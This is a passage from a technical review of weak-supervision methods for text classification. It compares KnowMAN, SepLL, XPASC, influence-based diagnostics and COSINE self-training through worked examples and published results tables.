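| Nothing | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 | −0.69 | −2.08 |

With λ = 0.5, the best representation contains only the weak label, so the classifier reproduces all 30 wrong labels. With λ = 2, the best representation is empty. No value of λ makes a representation of the true class better than both of these. When λ is low, an ideal extractor can detect that a review contains "incredible" or "brilliant", discard which word it was, and learn nothing from the rest of the review.

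In the original running example, each class has one labeling function, so the discriminator's task is the same as the classifier's. The extractor's loss then reduces to (1 − λ)H(Y|Z).

*Controllable Invariance through Adversarial Feature Learning* (Xie, Dai and colleagues, 2017) had already identified the general problem, deriving the same difference of two entropies for any attribute that a network should ignore. It calls the outcome "win-win" when the attribute is irrelevant to the task and "competing" when the attribute helps to predict the label. Lighting is irrelevant to who is in a portrait, so a network can ignore it without losing accuracy. Labeling functions are at the opposite extreme, because the attribute determines the label in the training data.

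*Adversarial Invariant Feature Learning with Accuracy Constraint for Domain Generalization* (Akuzawa, Iwasawa and Matsuo, 2019) makes the condition more exact. It proves that perfect hiding and the best accuracy are incompatible whenever the information shared by the domain and class exceeds the uncertainty about the class that remains after reading the input. For keyword functions, that uncertainty is zero because the text determines the weak label, and the shared information is as large as it can be. The paper also proves that when this uncertainty is zero, hiding as much as possible without reducing accuracy leaves H(LF|Y) of uncertainty about the domain. The representation in the table that contains only the weak label reaches this limit.

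### What perfect hiding would cost

Removing information about the labeling function from Z also removes information about the true class, because the two are correlated. Of the 100 film reviews with "incredible", 90 are positive, and of the 100 with "horrible", 20 are. If Z has the same distribution in both groups, a classifier that uses only Z must label the same share *p* of each group positive. It makes at least |90 − 100*p*| errors in the "incredible" group and at least |100*p* − 20| in the "horrible" group, which add up to at least 70 for any *p*. Its accuracy on the covered reviews is therefore at most 65%, even if it trains on gold labels, while the weak labels are 85% accurate.

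A general version of this limit comes from Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*. They prove that a classifier's error rates in two domains, added together, are at least

½(*d*_Y − *d*_Z)²,

where *d*_Y measures how much the proportions of the true classes differ between the domains, and *d*_Z how much the distributions of Z differ. Both are Jensen–Shannon distances, which run from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. The bound holds when *d*_Y is at least as large as *d*_Z. With the two groups of film reviews as domains, *d*_Y is 0.63. Perfect hiding makes *d*_Z zero, so the two error rates must add up to at least 0.20.

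The direct count above gives 0.70, so the bound is quite loose here, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't always as tight as possible. It is still useful because it also applies to partial hiding. It shows that bringing the two groups' representations closer raises the minimum error as long as the groups contain different shares of positive reviews. A later paper, *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020), calls methods that seek plain invariance "fundamentally flawed" in this situation.

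For two classes and two domains, *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning* (Zhao, Dan and colleagues, 2020) gives the exact maximum information about the class that a representation can keep while hiding the domain completely. This maximum is the entropy of the class minus Δ times the entropy of the domain, where Δ is the difference between the domains' shares of positive examples. Here, the labeling function is the domain. Among the covered reviews, the entropies of the true class and the labeling function are both 0.69, in the same units as the table, and Δ is 0.7. A representation that hides the function completely can therefore keep at most 0.20 of the 0.69 about the class.

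These limits don't apply to the 800 reviews without a vote, which are most of the data. A network might do better on those reviews if hiding the keywords made it learn from other words. Still, the limits mean that a more invariant network isn't necessarily better, and that λ needs careful tuning.

### Invariance within a class

One way to remove the conflict is to make the functions indistinguishable only among examples with the same label. The extractor's loss then becomes H(Y|Z) − λH(LF|Y,Z), and hiding the label does not reduce it, however large λ is. *Domain Generalization via Conditional Invariant Representation* (2018) uses two penalties of this kind to align each class's features across domains. Its guarantee assumes that the class proportions stay the same between the training domains and the new ones.

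Akuzawa and colleagues chose a related solution. Their extractor doesn't try to make the discriminator's predictions as wrong as possible. It tries to make them match each domain's share of the examples in the class. In the example with four keywords, the discriminator should end up giving "incredible" and "brilliant" a 50% probability each for every review with a positive weak label. Akuzawa and colleagues tested this on images in different styles, movement data from different people and speech from different speakers:

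| Method | Images | Movement | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discriminator | 67.4 | 84.0 | 62.4 |
| Reversed gradient, as in KnowMAN | 67.2 | 83.8 | 60.3 |
| Matching the shares within each class | 68.0 | 84.4 | 64.0 |

Reversing the gradient gave slightly worse results on every dataset than using no discriminator, and the correction gave slightly better ones. The correction's gains were small, at 0.4 to 1.6 points, and came in a setting where domain and class are much less closely linked than a labeling function and its label.

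A more basic difficulty is that the true class is unknown in weak supervision, so these methods would have to align functions within each *weak* label. The ideal representation would again contain only the weak label, including its errors. If each class had just one function, these methods would have nothing to align.

Even with gold labels, alignment within a class can remove useful evidence. *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (2020) points out that the right features satisfy the alignment condition only if their distribution within each class is the same in every domain. Suppose "incredible" occurs in reviews full of strong praise and "decent" in positive reviews with milder praise. Making the two groups look alike would partly hide how strongly a review praises the film, which is evidence about its class. In a synthetic dataset from the same paper, the right feature does satisfy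 the condition, but the methods still learned to use a misleading feature because its relation to the class was simpler, and a keyword is a similarly simple feature.

### Why large weights may still have worked

März and colleagues found that the best values of λ were 2 for YouTube and 5 for Spouse, with both TF-IDF and DistilBERT inputs. For IMDb, the best values were 4.9 with TF-IDF and 1 with DistilBERT. With ideal networks, nearly all of these values would have produced an empty representation, yet KnowMAN classified the examples reasonably well, so something in practice must differ from the derivation.

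The discriminator is the most obvious candidate. An ideal discriminator would detect every trace of a labeling function, but a real one is a small network that detects only some of them, so the extractor has to hide only those. *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training* (2018) notes that an imperfect discriminator may cause part of the error in such methods, and suggests training it for longer. KnowMAN trained the discriminator once per round for Spouse with DistilBERT, 5 times for YouTube and 50 times for IMDb with TF-IDF. If the discriminator is weak, λ mostly measures how much disturbance the extractor receives, and the threshold at 1 is no longer meaningful.

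Training also ends before the three parts settle into the outcome that the derivation describes. Experiments from 2019 by Zhao and colleagues, who used the same reversed-gradient method to adapt digit classifiers from one set of images to another, suggest why this matters. Accuracy on the new images peaked in fewer than 10 iterations and then declined slowly, while accuracy on the original images kept rising. Saving the best version during training, as März and colleagues did, would select a model near such a peak.

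The assumption of one function per example fits some datasets better than others. A long IMDb review can contain many of the 6,800 keywords, some positive and some negative. If its weak label comes from a majority vote and the credited function is in the minority, that function no longer determines the label, so the conflict is weaker than in the derivation. With thousands of functions, most of the discriminator's loss also concerns differences between functions for the same class, which the network can hide without losing the label.

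Finally, the goal is for the classifier to predict the true labels, not the weak ones. Akuzawa and colleagues found that a strong reversed gradient sometimes gave better results on a new domain than their own method, perhaps because it lowered accuracy on the training domains. KnowMAN could benefit in a similar way if it fails to predict some weak labels and many of those are wrong. Xie and colleagues also used weights of 1, 2 and 8 on different tasks, so values above 1 are not unusual, although in some of their tasks the attribute was nearly irrelevant to the answer.

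Later results are closer to the derivation. *XPASC* (März, Asgari and colleagues, 2022) retested KnowMAN with DistilBERT and found that the best λ was 0.5 on Spouse and IMDb, where values above 1 gave worse results, but still 2 on YouTube. The Spouse and YouTube results are averages over 15 random seeds, while the IMDb results come from a single run. The earlier value of 5 for Spouse may therefore be partly due to chance.

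It is unclear how much of KnowMAN's gain comes from hiding labeling-function signals. A reversed gradient disturbs training whatever the discriminator predicts, and many kinds of disturbance, such as randomly deleting words, reduce overfitting. A useful control would train the discriminator to predict randomly assigned groups instead of labeling functions. If the gain remained, hiding labeling-function signals would explain little of it.

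### Two branches that share one prediction

Stephan and colleagues observe that a match, meaning a labeling function's vote on an example, carries two kinds of information. A match by the "incredible" function is evidence that the review is positive, and it also shows that the review contains that word. KnowMAN tries to remove the second kind of information, while SepLL represents it in a separate part of the network.

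A pretrained RoBERTa first turns the text into a representation *z*. Two small networks then read *z*. The *class branch* gives one score to each class, and the *function branch* gives one score to each labeling function. A *mapping matrix* T connects them, with a row for each function and a column for each class. An entry is 1 if the function votes for that class and 0 otherwise. The combined scores for the functions are

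*f*(*z*) = *f*_class(*z*) Tᵀ + *f*_function(*z*).

In other words, each function receives the score of the class it votes for, plus a score of its own. A softmax turns the combined scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Here is how this works for a review with "incredible", when the class branch scores positive at 2 and negative at 0:

| | "incredible" | "brilliant" | "horrible" |
|---|---|---|---|
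| Score from the class branch | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Score from the function branch | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Combined score | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Predicted probability | 70.5% | 25.9% | 3.5% |

The training target splits the probability equally among the functions that matched. If only "incredible" matched, its target is 100%. For the thriller with the "horrible, brilliant villain", the targets are 50% for "horrible" and 50% for "brilliant". The loss is the cross-entropy between these targets and the predicted probabilities. SepLL trains on these targets instead of weak labels, so it needs no label model or majority vote.

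To classify a new text, SepLL discards the function branch and applies a softmax to the class scores alone. In the example, this gives the positive class a probability of 88%. The loss never compares this prediction with a class label, so only the mapping matrix determines which class each of the two scores represents.

### Keeping the class branch in use

The function branch could produce the combined scores by itself. If it gave the three functions scores of 3, 2 and 0 while the class branch gave both classes 0, the combined scores and the loss would be the same, but the class prediction would be 50% for every review.

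The way training begins makes this less likely. Suppose all scores start at zero, so each of the three functions has a probability of one third. For a review with "incredible", the gradient of the loss pushes the combined score of the "incredible" function up by ⅔ and pushes each of the other two down by ⅓. The push on a class score is the sum of the pushes on its functions, so the positive class goes up by ⅔ − ⅓ = ⅓, and the negative class goes down by ⅓. The class branch starts to learn the right association from the first update, and it stops learning only when the combined predictions fit the matches. Stephan and colleagues offer a similar explanation, and add that predicting matches through the class branch is less accurate but needs fewer parameters.

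They also use four measures to send more information through the class branch:

- *Weight decay* penalises large parameters throughout the network.
- A further penalty of the same type applies only to the function branch.
- *Noise injection* adds false matches. When a function matches an example, each other function for the same class may also count as a match, with a small probability.
- Examples that no function covers join the training data, with equal targets for all functions.

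The penalty on the function branch is easiest to understand when applied to the scores themselves. If the function branch alone produces the combined scores of 3 and 2 for the two positive functions, its squared scores sum to 9 + 4 = 13. If the class branch contributes 2.5 to both, the function branch needs only 0.5 and −0.5, whose squares sum to 0.5. The penalty therefore moves whatever the functions for a class have in common into the class branch.

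However, "horrible" is the only negative function in this example, so its whole score can move to the class branch, which would then learn to detect the word "horrible". With one function per class, as in the original running example, the penalty would turn the class branch into the two-word classifier that the method is supposed to prevent. SepLL needs several functions per class, preferably ones that rely on different evidence.

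False matches create some of this overlap artificially. For example, a review containing "incredible" might sometimes also be counted as a match for "brilliant". The function branch can't predict the extra match from the keywords in the text, but a higher positive score raises the scores of both functions.

It is less clear that the treatment of uncovered examples helps. Equal targets push the network toward favoring no labeling function, which could also teach the class branch to score the classes equally. But the prediction depends only on which class scores higher, so a small difference between the scores is enough.

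Stephan and colleagues removed each measure in turn and averaged the results over eight WRENCH datasets:

| Version of SepLL | Average score |
|---|---|
| All four measures | 83.14 |
| Without weight decay | 82.73 |
| Without the penalty on the function branch | 82.59 |
| Without uncovered examples | 82.11 |
| Without false matches | 81.77 |
| None of the four | 80.85 |

False matches help most, and the four measures together add 2.3 points. The gain is largest on TREC, at 6.5 points, followed by 4.4 on Yelp and 3.3 on Spouse. On YouTube, AGNews and SemEval it is less than half a point. Some scores are identical between versions. For instance, removing weight decay makes no difference on five of the eight datasets. This is probably because the researchers chose the settings for each dataset by validation score and could set three of the measures to zero, so the best version often left some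 of them out.

The version with none of the measures does well, which is surprising because nothing in its loss rules out a collapse. However, the separation is only partial even in the full model, where the class branch still contains much of the information needed to predict which labeling functions match.

### KnowMAN and SepLL on WRENCH

The same experiments compare both methods with RoBERTa trained on majority-vote labels. The scores are F1 for SMS and Spouse and accuracy for the other datasets.

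| Dataset | Majority vote | KnowMAN | SepLL, none of the four measures | SepLL | Gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 85.76 | 59.00 | 82.13 | 83.57 | 93.25 |
| Yelp | 89.91 | 76.76 | 86.89 | 91.32 | 97.13 |
| Youtube | 96.56 | 94.00 | 97.08 | 97.50 | 95.68 |
| SMS | 94.17 | 92.80 | 93.85 | 95.45 | 96.31 |
| AGNews | 86.88 | 84.68 | 85.14 | 85.47 | 91.39 |
| TREC | 66.28 | 65.20 | 74.80 | 81.25 | 96.68 |
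| Spouse | 17.99 | 25.48 | 39.89 | 43.20 | – |
| SemEval | 84.00 | 80.50 | 86.99 | 87.33 | 93.23 |
| Average | 77.69 | 72.30 | 80.85 | 83.14 | – |

With the same labeling functions and pretrained model, SepLL beats majority vote on six of the eight datasets and by 5.5 points on average. More than half of the gain comes from the Spouse dataset. On the other seven datasets, SepLL averages 88.8, majority vote 86.2 and gold labels 94.8, so SepLL closes about 30% of the gap between majority vote and gold labels. Its average lead falls to 1.0 point when both methods are combined with COSINE, a form of self-training.

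The results across datasets partly fit the reasoning about functions per class. SepLL gains 15 points on TREC, which has 68 functions for six classes. It does worse than majority vote on IMDb, which has 9 functions for two classes, and on AGNews, which has 9 for four. Stephan and colleagues attribute these losses to the combination of few functions and a lot of data. But Spouse also has only 9 functions and shows the largest gain, so the number of functions can't fully explain the results.

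KnowMAN beats majority vote only on Spouse. On IMDb, its accuracy is 59.00%, lower than the 71.04% that majority vote reaches without a classifier. It is also far below the 76% to 77% in KnowMAN's own paper, which used a different set of labeling functions.

This is not quite a fair test of KnowMAN. Stephan and colleagues used settings similar to the original paper's without tuning them for these datasets, whereas for SepLL they searched a grid that allows 288 combinations. They set the learning rate of KnowMAN's extractor to 0.0001, twice the highest rate they tried for SepLL, and they don't report λ. If they kept λ at 2 or more, the derivation above would predict this kind of damage. The results therefore show that KnowMAN is sensitive to its settings, which is a serious weakness when gold labels for tuning are scarce, but they don't show how well it would do after tuning.

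The 2022 tests by März and colleagues give some indication of how much the discriminator helps, because the researchers chose its weight, λ, separately for each dataset. On Spouse and IMDb, KnowMAN did better than DistilBERT trained on majority-vote labels, but so did the same network without the discriminator. On TREC, KnowMAN and majority vote performed about equally well, and the best λ was 0.001, which gives the discriminator almost no influence.

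## Measuring how much a model relies on its labeling functions

We can't tell from test accuracy alone whether KnowMAN makes a network use broader evidence or only disturbs its training. März and colleagues therefore designed XPASC, a score based on the words that affect a classifier's predictions. The score is high if those words are associated with a class in general, and low if they are associated with a single labeling function.

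### How XPASC works

The calculation has four steps:

1. Remove one word from a weakly labeled training example and measure how much the classifier's prediction changes.
2. Take the word's association with the example's class and subtract its association with the labeling function that matched. If several functions matched, add up the differences.
3. Multiply the two results.
4. Repeat this for all words and examples, take the average, and add one.

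Adding one shifts every score by the same amount, so it doesn't affect comparisons.

The change in prediction is a *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, Σ P ln(P/Q), where P is the probability of a class with the word present, Q is its probability without the word, and the sum runs over the classes. It is zero if removing the word leaves the probabilities unchanged.

März and colleagues measure association in two ways. One is *positive pointwise mutual information* (PPMI), which for a word *f* and a class or function *z* is

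ln [P(*f*, *z*) / (P(*f*) × P(*z*))],

with negative values set to zero. It is large when the word and *z* occur together more often than they would by chance. The other is a chi-square score, which squares the gap between the observed and expected number of joint occurrences and divides by the expected number.

For example, suppose "incredible", "brilliant", "horrible" and "tedious" each supply 50 of 200 weak labels. One of the reviews is "An incredible and moving film". The word "moving" occurs in 20 of the 200 reviews: 6 labeled by the "incredible" function, 12 by the "brilliant" function and 2 by the negative functions. The other three words are equally common everywhere, so their associations are zero. Two classifiers both give the review a 95% probability of being positive, but they depend on different words:

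| | "incredible" | "moving" |
|---|---|---|
| PPMI with the positive class | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| PPMI with the "incredible" function | 1.39 | 0.18 |
| Difference | −0.69 | 0.41 |
| Keyword classifier: probability without the word | 55% | 94% |
| Keyword classifier: KL divergence | 0.41 | 0.001 |
| Broader classifier: probability without the word | 85% | 70% |
| Broader classifier: KL divergence | 0.05 | 0.20 |

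For the keyword classifier, the products add up to −0.283. Dividing by the number of words, five, and adding one gives a score of 0.943. For the broader classifier, the sum is 0.046 and the score is 1.009.

### Scores and accuracy

März and colleagues calculated XPASC for KnowMAN with different values of λ, which controls how strongly the network hides the labeling functions. They also counted how often the most important word in an example changed between λ = 0 and λ = 4 from one associated with a misleading function to one associated with the correct class.

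| Dataset | XPASC as λ rises | Best λ for classification | Such changes | Covered training examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | rises | 2 | 12 | 1,382 |
| Spouse | rises, with a dip | 0.5 | 267 | 5,734 |
| IMDb | rises | 0.5 | 7 | 39,998 |
| TREC | rises less clearly | 0.001 | – | – |

The score therefore mostly moves in the expected direction, but classification doesn't improve with it. On Spouse and IMDb, the score keeps rising well past the best λ.

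The changes in the most important word are also rare. If the counts come from the covered training examples, the changes occur in 0.9% of the YouTube comments, 4.7% of the Spouse pairs and 0.02% of the IMDb reviews. Even the Spouse figure is hard to interpret without a count of changes in the opposite direction.

DistilBERT trained on Snorkel's labels has the best generalization score (the highest XPASC) on YouTube, Spouse and IMDb, but it classifies worse than KnowMAN on all three. On Spouse and IMDb, it classifies worst of all the models compared. Its accuracy on IMDb was 49% in the original KnowMAN experiments, so it may have been doing no better than chance there.

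### Why a high score can mislead

One problem is that the class in XPASC is the weak label. März and colleagues use only weakly labeled data because practitioners may have no gold labels. But the labeling functions determine the weak labels, so the two associations that XPASC subtracts are closely related. When neither PPMI value is cut off at zero, their difference is

ln [P(*f* | class) / P(*f* | function)].

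In the original running example, each class has one function, so the reviews labeled positive are exactly those that the "incredible" function labeled. The difference is then zero for every word, and every classifier, including the two-word classifier, scores 1.

More labeling functions help only partly. If "moving" were equally common in reviews labeled by "incredible" and by "brilliant", a good classifier should use it as shared evidence, but its difference would still be zero. In the example, it gets a positive value because it occurs more often with "brilliant". XPASC thus rewards a classifier for switching from one function's signals to another's for the same class.

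In one of the paper's examples, a sentence about "Kate's father and second wife Inger", KnowMAN shifts the most important word from "father" to "wife". "Wife" is better evidence of marriage, but it is also a keyword of one of the Spouse labeling functions. In another Spouse example, the most important word becomes "pouty", which isn't evidence about marriage.

Gold labels would make the measure more informative. Suppose "moving" occurs in 18% of truly positive reviews and 2% of truly negative ones, regardless of which labeling function matched. Reviews labeled by "incredible" are 90% positive, so 16.4% of them contain "moving". The difference is now ln(0.18/0.164), or 0.09, so a classifier gets credit for using the word.

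Another problem is that a classifier can raise its score by ignoring the text. If it makes the same prediction for every review, removing a word changes nothing, so it scores 1. This is higher than the keyword classifier's score in the example. It would also be higher than the score of a classifier that responds equally to every word. The words in a function's reviews are, on average, at least as typical of those reviews as of the whole class, so without the cutoff at zero, the average difference can't be positive.

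As the previous section showed, a strong discriminator can push the network to hide the weak label itself. The predictions would then depend less on any word, which would reduce both reliance on labeling functions and accuracy. This might explain why XPASC keeps rising at large values of λ.

An experiment with rescaled scores is consistent with this explanation. März and colleagues divided each word's effect by the largest effect in its example, among other adjustments. On YouTube, models with different values of λ formed separate groups before rescaling but were mixed together afterward. The researchers concluded that rescaling loses important information. Another possibility is that the groups had differed mainly in how much words changed their predictions, and less in which words did. Because the researchers made several adjustments together, the experiment can't separate these possibilities.

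### Errors and tiny differences

Two of the paper's statements about its formulas are wrong. One gives the range of the change in prediction as zero to one, but KL divergence has no upper limit. If removing a word lowers the probability of a positive review from 99% to 20%, the divergence is 1.54. A few large changes can therefore strongly affect the average.

The paper also wrongly describes a high chi-square score as a sign that a word is independent of the class. A high score is a sign that the two are associated, since the score is zero when the observed and expected counts are equal. The error may be only in the description, because the paper's lists of strongly associated words include sensible choices such as "subscribe" and "married".

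A more serious limitation, which März and colleagues acknowledge, is that the chi-square score doesn't distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it. With two classes, a word that occurs ten more times than expected in one must occur ten fewer times than expected in the other. Squaring removes the sign, so the words rank in the same order for both classes. This is why "sister" is among the ten words most associated with marriage in the Spouse data, although it is usually evidence against marriage. A classifier could get credit for treating such a word as evidence for the wrong class.

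The XPASC scores of KnowMAN models differ only in the third or fourth decimal place. Such small differences aren't a problem in themselves, since XPASC averages over many words that have almost no effect. On YouTube, the 15 runs for each λ also gave fairly consistent chi-square scores. But we can't translate a difference of 0.001 into a number of copied errors or a loss of accuracy, and the scale depends on the dataset and the association measure.

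März and colleagues explain the weak link between XPASC and accuracy as *benign overfitting*, in which a model fits noisy training labels and still predicts well on new data. They suggest that the right λ leaves a useful amount of this overfitting. Overfitting could be benign when the label errors are random and affect predictions only near the mislabeled examples. Overfitting to "incredible" is different, because the word recurs in new reviews and causes the same errors there. A simpler explanation for the best λ is that keywords are often good evidence, so reducing their influence too much lowers accuracy.

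### Accuracy by number of matches

A more direct check is to group the test examples by how many labeling functions match them. A model that relies heavily on triggers should do much worse on examples that contain none. Stephan and colleagues report these results for SepLL, with the number of test examples in parentheses. The scores are F1 for SMS and Spouse and accuracy for the other datasets.

| Dataset | No match | One match | Two matches |
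|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 81.6 (304) | 84.4 (1,521) | 82.8 (593) |
| Yelp | 91.0 (611) | 91.3 (1,463) | 91.5 (1,092) |
| YouTube | 88.9 (18) | 100.0 (86) | 98.8 (86) |
| SMS | 95.1 (302) | 97.4 (148) | 88.9 (37) |
| AGNews | 77.5 (3,699) | 88.4 (5,622) | 90.8 (2,318) |
| TREC | 94.7 (19) | 81.4 (301) | 73.8 (84) |
| Spouse | 22.1 (1,951) | 49.5 (519) | 62.8 (196) |

Stephan and colleagues conclude that SepLL generalizes beyond its labeling functions, since on most datasets other than Spouse it performs nearly as well on examples that no labeling function matches as on those with a match. The results for IMDb, Yelp and SMS support this. But accuracy on AGNews is 11 points lower without a match, and the YouTube and TREC groups without matches are too small to be very informative.

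The Spouse gap may also look worse than it is, because F1 tends to be lower when a smaller share of the pairs are married. A classifier that finds 60% of married pairs and wrongly flags 5% of unmarried ones has an F1 of 70 if 30% of the pairs are married, but only 47 if 5% are. Married couples probably make up a smaller share of the pairs without a match, so F1 would be lower on those pairs even if the classifier worked equally well on them.

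A gap doesn't prove overfitting either, because news articles without typical topic words may also be harder for a model trained on gold labels. Comparing the two models' gaps would show how much of the difficulty comes from weak supervision.

This check measures coverage expansion and can miss copied errors. One could find those errors by separating the covered test examples with correct weak labels from those with incorrect ones. The two-word classifier would misclassify every review with an incorrect weak label.

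### Predicting which functions match

If a model's internal representation can be used to predict which labeling functions match a text, the model may have retained their signals. Stephan and colleagues tested this on SepLL's two branches and predicted matches with an average F1 of 91.9 from the function branch and 88.5 from the class branch. They took this as evidence that SepLL only partly separates class information from labeling function information.

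The high F1 of the class branch is misleading, however, because most functions don't match most texts. The IMDb test set has 2,500 reviews and there are nine functions, so 22,500 matches are possible, of which 2,953 occur. Always predicting "no match" would therefore be 86.88% accurate, the same as the class branch. The two accuracies also agree to two decimal places on Yelp, YouTube, SMS, AGNews and Spouse. On TREC and SemEval, the class branch is less accurate than always predicting "no match".

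The cutoff for predicting a match explains the IMDb result. Stephan and colleagues counted a match as predicted if its probability was more than four times what it would be if all functions were equally likely. With nine functions, the cutoff is about 44%. The class branch gives every function for the same class the same probability, and each IMDb class has four or five functions, so no function can get more than 25%.

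The other measure, cross-entropy, doesn't use a cutoff, and lower values mean better predictions. Treating all functions as equally likely gives an average cross-entropy of 3.15, compared with 2.83 for the class branch and 2.06 for the full model. The class branch therefore has some information about matches, but much less than the F1 suggests.

Even a flawless classifier would contain some information about which labeling function matched a review, because the true class helps to predict the function. In the running example, 90 of the 110 covered positive reviews match "incredible". Only information beyond what the true class provides would suggest that a model has kept the functions' signals.

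### Tracing a prediction to its votes

*Influence functions* estimate how a model's loss on a test example would change if one part of the training data had slightly more weight. *Understanding Programmatic Weak Supervision via Source-aware Influence Function* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) applies these functions to individual labeling-function votes.

Suppose two functions vote positive on a review and one votes negative, and the label is the share of votes for each class. If the end model gives the review a probability *p* of being positive, its training loss is

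−⅓ ln *p* − ⅓ ln *p* − ⅓ ln(1 − *p*),

with one term for each vote. The influence of a term on a test example is approximately

−*g*_test · H⁻¹ *g*_vote,

where *g*_test and *g*_vote are the gradients of the test loss and the vote's term, and H describes the curvature of the whole training loss. A positive value means that giving the vote more weight would increase the test loss. Adding the influences of all of a function's votes gives the influence of the function. For label models such as Snorkel's, which don't simply average the votes, Zhang and colleagues first fit an approximation that does.

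In one test, image classifiers trained on paintings, clip art and other styles served as labeling functions. The end model mistook a photograph of a dog for a golf club. The same training image had the most influence on this error whether the labels came from Dawid–Skene or Snorkel. But the most influential labeling function was the painting classifier with one label model and the clip-art classifier with the other. Calculating influence only for whole training examples would not have revealed this difference.

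Influence scores also help find wrong votes. Zhang and colleagues ranked votes by influence and measured average precision, which is 1 if every wrong vote ranks above every correct one. With majority-vote labels, the best version of their method averaged 0.88 across 13 datasets, compared with 0.64 for a nearest-neighbor classifier trained on the same gold validation examples. The advantage was smaller on the three text datasets, where their method averaged 0.88 and simply ranking votes by their disagreement with the merged label gave 0.84.

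Removing harmful terms and retraining reduced the average test loss from 0.78 to 0.51, while removing whole training examples reduced it to 0.66. These experiments used logistic regression on fixed features, for which influence is much easier to estimate than for a fully fine-tuned language model.

However, a labeling function can influence a prediction even when the model isn't relying on its trigger. The "incredible" function might strongly influence the prediction for a review that doesn't contain the word, because the model learned from the function's votes that "moving" is also a sign of praise. That would be coverage expansion, the opposite of overfitting. To tell them apart, one would also need to know which words the model uses.

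Guan and Koudas (2024) object in *WeShap* that source-aware influence doesn't directly measure a function's effect on accuracy. They use *Shapley values*, which average the gain from adding a function over every order in which the functions could be added. Suppose one function votes correctly on a review and another votes incorrectly. The correct function raises the probability of the right label from 50% to 100% if it's added first, and from 0% to 50% if it's added second. Its Shapley value is therefore 0.5, and the incorrect function's is −0.5.

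Retraining a model for every combination would take too long, so Guan and Koudas calculated Shapley values for a simple system that combines majority vote with a nearest-neighbor classifier. They then ranked the functions by value and trained other end models on the top 10, the top 20 and so on. With majority-vote labels, average accuracy was 80.3%, compared with 79.8% for source-aware influence and 78.3% for a random order. With Snorkel labels, the figures were 76.8%, 73.2% and 72.1%. Shapley values are somewhat better for choosing functions, but they don't show whether a model copies a function's rule either.

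### Changing the trigger at test time

We can test reliance on a trigger by changing it and seeing whether the prediction changes. For example, replacing "an incredible mess" with "an unbelievable mess" keeps the meaning but removes the trigger "incredible". A classifier that has learned what "mess" means should still predict a negative review.

A keyword function's trigger words are already in its code. Other shortcuts are usually harder to find because nobody knows in advance which words to change. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) proposes a way to test whether methods that highlight important words can reveal them. Some settings of these methods that earlier researchers had considered inferior were better at finding shortcuts, so a measure like XPASC may also depend on how it determines which words matter.

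One could also insert the triggers into other reviews, for example by adding "incredible" to negative reviews, as in "an incredible waste of time", and count how often the prediction becomes positive. Dong and colleagues compare seed words to *backdoor attacks*, in which an attacker adds a word to some training documents and changes their labels, so that the trained model predicts the attacker's label whenever that word appears.

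The mental-health studies described earlier did the reverse, removing or masking the names of conditions in test posts. One could also test for keyword reliance directly by measuring robustness, as Lang and colleagues define it, on paraphrases that replace "incredible" with a word such as "unbelievable".

Some predictions can reasonably change when "incredible" is removed, because the word is real evidence of a positive review. A useful baseline is the same model trained on gold labels. If removing "incredible" reverses 40% of the weakly supervised model's predictions and 10% of the gold-label model's, the 30-point difference is a better estimate of overfitting than the full 40%.

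## Relabeling and selecting the training examples

If a classifier corrects even some of the wrong labels it was trained on, its predictions contain information that the labels lack. Several methods use such predictions to replace weak labels, reweight the labeling functions' votes or drop examples whose labels look wrong. This can be circular, because a classifier that has learned only the labeling functions' keywords will predict the same labels that those keywords produced.

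Suppose the two-word classifier from the running example labels all 1,000 film reviews, and a new classifier trains on the most confident of these labels. The two-word classifier gives each of the 200 reviews with "incredible" or "horrible" a probability near 0% or 100%, and each of the other 800 a probability of about 50%. The new training set therefore consists of the same 200 reviews with their original labels, 30 of which are wrong. Repeating the procedure changes nothing, and the 800 reviews from which the classifier could learn other words never enter the training set. A method needs some evidence about the class that doesn't come from the keywords to avoid this problem.

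### Self-training after a short start

Yu, Zuo and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pre-trained Language Model with Weak Supervision*, take this evidence from a pretrained model that has barely begun to fit the weak labels. Their method, COSINE, first fine-tunes RoBERTa very briefly on majority-vote labels. On IMDb, this phase lasts 160 steps of 16 reviews each, or about 15% of one pass through the covered reviews. COSINE then stops using the weak labels and trains on all the examples, covered or not, using the model's own predictions as *pseudolabels*, which it updates at regular intervals.

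A pseudolabel is a sharpened prediction. COSINE squares each class probability, divides it by a total for that class so that common classes don't take over, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Each example also gets a weight,

ω = 1 − H / ln C,

where H is the entropy of the pseudolabel and C is the number of classes. The weight is 1 for a certain label and 0 for an even split. Examples below a threshold drop out. With two equally common classes, the figures are:

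| Predicted probability of positive | Pseudolabel | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 69% | 0.11 |
| 80% | 94% | 0.68 |
| 90% | 99% | 0.90 |

The threshold for IMDb is 0.7, so only examples with a predicted probability of at least about 81% for one class count.

The loss has two further terms. For each pair of examples whose representations are a distance *d* apart, the *contrastive term* adds *d*² if their pseudolabels agree and max(0, γ − *d*)² if they differ. This pulls examples of the same class together and pushes examples of different classes at least γ apart. The *confidence penalty* grows as a prediction moves away from an even split, from 0.22 when the model gives one class a probability of 80% to 1.61 at 99%. It should keep the model from becoming overconfident in wrong pseudolabels.

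Yu and colleagues removed these parts one at a time on five datasets. The averages are:

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on weak labels | 72.6 |
| Short initial phase only | 77.9 |
| Self-training without weights, contrastive term or penalty | 80.3 |
| COSINE with all-or-nothing pseudolabels | 82.9 |
| COSINE without weights | 84.2 |
| COSINE without the contrastive term | 84.3 |
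| COSINE without the confidence penalty | 84.3 |
| Full COSINE | 86.6 |

Stopping early adds about 5 points by itself, and plain self-training adds only 2.4 more. The early stop also lets COSINE break the loop. At that point, the model might give "an incredible mess" a 60% chance of being positive, so COSINE drops the review and its wrong label no longer matters. An uncovered review that calls the plot "tedious" might get 10%, so it enters the training set as a negative example, and the model learns a word that no labeling function uses.

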